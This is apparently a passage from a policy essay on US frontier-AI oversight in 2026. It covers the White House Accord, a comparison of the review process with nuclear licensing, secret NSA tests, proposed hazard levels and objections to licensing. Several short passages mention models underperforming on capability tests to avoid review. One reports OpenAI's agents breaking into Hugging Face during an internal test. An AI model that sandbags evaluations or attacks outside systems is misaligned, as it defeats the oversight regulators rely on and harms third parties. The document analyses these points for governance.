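On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which appear in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

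| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Nothing in it requires the six companies to adopt the same standards, so they may not set a common safety level that every model must reach. The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as written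 without establishing that they are strong enough, which is also a weakness of the audits Illinois will require.

Under the Accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for those standards to become law eventually. Aviation's main software and battery standards also came from industry committees, but they help companies meet binding rules, which the Accord lacks.

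The task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's actions together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step created one. In its view, the president now controls what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. Adam Conner wrote both this analysis and the October article on the framework's open questions, so they are not independent.

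The Congressional Research Service describes the order's review process as voluntary and short of formal licensing. A comparison with nuclear licensing shows why the label is disputed:

| | Nuclear power plant | Frontier model under the 2026 federal process |
|---|---|---|
| Is it illegal to go ahead without approval? | Yes | No, unless the government issues an order like the one against Anthropic |
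| What is the standard? | Published rules, or criteria the NRC has accepted | Unpublished |
| What happens if the review runs late? | The applicant still has no license | The order does not specify |
| Must officials give reasons? | Yes | Not under the order |
| Where can the applicant appeal? | Within the NRC, then in federal court | The order provides no appeal |

The dispute is largely about what would happen to a company that refused a request. De Mooy doubts that the government has statutory authority to make companies hand over their models for review, unless it uses something like the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry. But she thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI accepted its limited release two weeks after the government shut off Anthropic's models.

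That timing suggests pressure, but it doesn't show that officials would have punished OpenAI for refusing. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. If officials restricted those models because they were dangerous, a more cooperative company with an equally dangerous model would have faced the same order. The administration has not published enough to show whether that was the reason.

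The United States has no legal licensing system for frontier models, but the government has shown that it can take a model off the market, and a company planning a launch has good reason to seek its approval. The company gets less from this arrangement than a reactor owner gets from a license, which sets out what the owner may do.

### The case for classified tests and speed

Some secrecy is justified. A realistic test of hacking ability may include software flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would help attackers. Developers could also train a model to fail the published tasks while keeping most of its hacking ability. They would want a low score because a high one brings government review.

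The NSA is a sensible choice to run such a test because it knows how sophisticated attackers work. De Mooy, a critic of the secrecy, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified.

The process was also fast. GPT-5.6 waited twelve days for general release, while Kairos Power waited 26 months for a permit to build its first Hermes test reactor. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. During a 26-month review it would grow by a factor of

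2^(26/4) ≈ 90,

so the approved model would be obsolete by the time it came out. During a 30-day review, it would grow by only about 20 percent.

Officials could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the strength of evidence they need and the possible outcomes without revealing any test questions. De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption and computer hardware have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment.

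A public threshold based on computing power would be simpler, because a developer knows how much a model will use before training begins. But De Mooy warns that developers can stay under it, and that more efficient methods can produce the same ability with less computing. Further training can also make a finished model more dangerous without much more computing. She would use computing power only to decide which models need a closer look.

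The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the tests. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision.

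The NRC and the FAA also write rules and then apply them. Outsiders can check their work because the rules are public, and the NRC has an advisory committee that publishes its disagreements. The research centers would help catch technical errors, but they depend on the Defense Department for much of their funding, so they would offer less protection against political favoritism.

### What outsiders can check

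A developer in this process can't reliably predict whether its model will be covered or what would satisfy the reviewers. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will review a model. She also wants them to have a written explanation of any decision, a way to get a restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. Even Oklo, which had no settled design code to meet, learned from the NRC's denial letter what information was missing.

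A court would have little basis for reviewing the government's decisions. OpenAI agreed to a request, so it had no formal order to challenge. Anthropic faced export controls, but the 2018 law behind most Commerce Department export controls exempts such decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A company can mainly argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In a nuclear case, judges can compare the NRC's decision with the agency's rules and written safety evaluation.

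A rival can't tell whether it received equal treatment. Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 100 tasks and covers any model that completes at least 60. One company's model has a 62 percent chance of completing each task, and a competitor's has a 58 percent chance. If the results are independent, the stronger model will score below 60 about 30 percent of the time, and the weaker one will reach 60 about 38 percent of the time. The chance that only the weaker model is covered is therefore

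0.30 × 0.38 ≈ 0.11,

or about one in nine. Its developer might suspect favoritism when the cause was luck. With the scores and the number of tasks, an outside statistician could at least see how close the two results were.

The Center for American Progress worries that officials could deliberately play favorites. They could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but as long as the criteria are secret, honest officials can't easily prove that their decisions are fair.

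Customers have the same problem with the list of trusted partners, since a hospital or a small security firm can't find out what would qualify it for early access. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria based on what an organization does.

Secrecy also makes it harder to build a design code from individual decisions, which the Atomic Energy Commission and the FAA have both done. The NSA may learn a lot from each model it reviews, but other developers and researchers can't use those lessons if they are kept secret.

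### Starting with broad duties

Proposals for a proper regime differ most in what an examiner would judge a model against. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles and make them more specific over time, so the examiner would at first apply a duty such as keeping frontier systems "safe and secure".

A regulator could write specific rules for some requirements sooner than for others. It might specify now how companies must encrypt model parameters, while leaving "safe enough to release" as a general duty for years. Schuett and colleagues apply this reasoning to nine practices, including capability tests, information sharing and the prevention of misuse.

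During those first years, the examiner would be in much the same position as METR was when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, except that the examiner could require changes. The proposal relies on close oversight, on the assumption that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Under the Accord, developers instead set their own internal standards and hire their own auditor.

Nuclear regulation also moved from broad principles to specific limits, but the Atomic Energy Commission could use laboratory experiments to find those limits. AI regulators would need research to learn which safeguards reduce harm, and close oversight of companies won't automatically produce that research.

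### Sorting models by hazard

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes more definite criteria for examiners. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

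The proposal borrows from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The examiner would ask which level a model belongs to and whether the developer has the safeguards for that level. An inspector could check fairly well for safeguards such as access controls and isolated computers.

Assigning the level is much harder. The Energy Department sorts facilities largely by how much radioactive material they contain, which engineers can measure. Biosafety levels depend more on judgment, but they usually apply to organisms that scientists have studied. A new AI model might perform below its ability in tests, or gain an ability when someone connects it to better tools. A regulator could place a model at a high level until the developer showed that a lower one was appropriate, but the developer would then need an inability argument, with all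 the weaknesses of such arguments.

Six months is also very little time. The Atomic Energy Commission took more than five years to get from its first draft criteria to Appendix A, and the joint aviation standard for machine learning has taken seven years so far. Agencies could probably publish broad levels by the deadline, but they are less likely to produce tests that reliably sort models into those levels.

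The framework's other main idea is to put independent examiners inside the companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. They could see problems that a written report leaves out, such as Anthropic's agents running without monitoring or its contractors using models without biological weapons filters. Examiners who work beside the same people for years may grow too sympathetic to them, so the NRC limits how long its inspectors can stay at one plant.

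### Bills and other federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. De Mooy says it would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require developers to evaluate certain AI models before deployment. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

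As these accounts describe them, the bills mainly specify who must test, audit or report. An examiner would still need a standard for what result is good enough.

OpenAI published a proposal the day after Trump signed the executive order. The proposal would write state laws such as California's into federal law, prevent states from adding their own rules, and strengthen CAISI as the main federal evaluator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Since the state laws rely on companies' own frameworks, a federal version would have the same weakness unless CAISI could also set requirements.

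After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI went further in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It called on governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before deployment.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to have adequate safeguards against the use of a model's dangerous capabilities, with independent assessors verifying compliance. It also wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to reverse the decision. A power to restrict models needs less detailed standards than a license because the government would use it only in exceptional cases. Officials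 would have to show why a particular model was dangerous, whereas a license would require the developer to show that it was safe.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on November 18. It lists ten gaps in regulation. The first two are the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and the lack of legal powers to get access to models. Others include gaps in independent verification, safety evidence before release, and the power to stop a model.

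An examiner needs a definition of acceptable risk to decide whether to approve a model. Suppose a developer shows that its model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a major cyberattack in the next year. Without that definition, the examiner can check the estimate but can't say whether 1 percent is too high.

The committee deals separately with two situations that a license for public release could easily miss. The first is the use of models inside the company, including during training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review that began 30 days before release could have come too late. The second is irreversible release. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters.

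De Mooy raises a related problem for licensing models one at a time. Many agents may share information and tools, so a group of them can do things that tests of a single model would not reveal. She suggests reviewing the whole system, including the tools and data its agents can reach, and holding whoever assembles it responsible.

### Objections to licensing, and replies

#### Standards do not exist yet

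If nobody knows how to measure whether a model is safe, a license may be little more than an official's opinion. Mistakes would also be common. Suppose 2 models in every 100 are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 70 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. On average it would flag

(2 × 0.7) + (98 × 0.1) = 11.2 models,

of which only 1.4 would be dangerous. Seven out of eight refusals would be wrong, and the test would still miss 0.6 of a dangerous model per 100.

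A flagged model need not be refused. De Mooy proposes a fixed set of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named law. A false alarm that leads to two weeks of further tests does much less harm than one that leads to a ban. Having these options makes an imperfect test more useful, although it doesn't help with the dangerous models the test misses.

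The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors for more than a decade before it had design criteria, a precedent that supporters of licensing can also cite. But its reviewers understood the physics well enough to estimate what could go wrong, and AI reviewers have less to rely on. The precedent better supports early licensing of what examiners can already check, such as computer security and the isolation of test environments.

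#### Large companies would benefit

Licensing has fixed costs, which are a greater burden on small companies. If an application costs $20 million, that is 0.1 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 10 percent for one that takes in $200 million. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, critics suspected that a leading company wanted to burden its competitors.

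A government can limit the damage by licensing only the most capable models, which already cost so much to train that few small companies try. But Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, which is much more plausible for a large company than for a new competitor. A regime that starts with vague duties could therefore favor large companies until the rules become specific.

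The informal approach of 2026 may be worse for newcomers than a license with a public standard would be. De Mooy argues that smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups lack the standing to negotiate with the White House. With a public standard, a new company could at least prepare for the same questions as everyone else.

#### Reviews could take years

The NRC's record gives critics good reason to worry about delay. NuScale applied for approval of a small water-cooled reactor design at the end of 2016, and the NRC did not finish certifying it until January 2023. A similar delay would be far more damaging in AI, because foreign competitors would keep releasing models outside the American licensing system.

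The NRC is not to blame for every slow review. Oklo's application was incomplete, and the NRC finished TerraPower's technical review early. An AI regulator can also test a model immediately, whereas a nuclear regulator has to wait for someone to build the plant.

Faster reviews can reduce safety, though, and are an improvement only if the examiner still does the necessary work. In a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf examine efforts to speed up nuclear projects by weakening established methods of risk analysis and safety thresholds.

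De Mooy would set a maximum review period, after which the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. From 1938 to 1962, American drug law similarly let a company sell a new drug if officials did not object in time. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and in 1962 Congress began requiring the agency's approval before a drug could be sold. A time limit on AI reviews would also need a way to pause when a developer withheld information.

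#### There are too few reviewers

Licensing may take fewer people than this objection implies. If six companies each submitted four models a year, and each review took ten specialists six weeks, the reviews would require 1,440 person-weeks of work, or about 32 people working 45 weeks a year. Putting five resident examiners in each company would add 30 people. The total, about 62, would still be well below the staff of Britain's offshore safety division after its first year.

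Finding 62 qualified people would be difficult. Many of the best candidates work for the companies they would review, often for far more than a government salary, and anyone who ran the NSA's tests would also need a security clearance. The federally funded research centers already employ some cleared specialists. Schuett and colleagues consider it urgent to build up the regulator's expertise and would also use outside experts. However, more reviewers would not make up for the lack of a reliable test.
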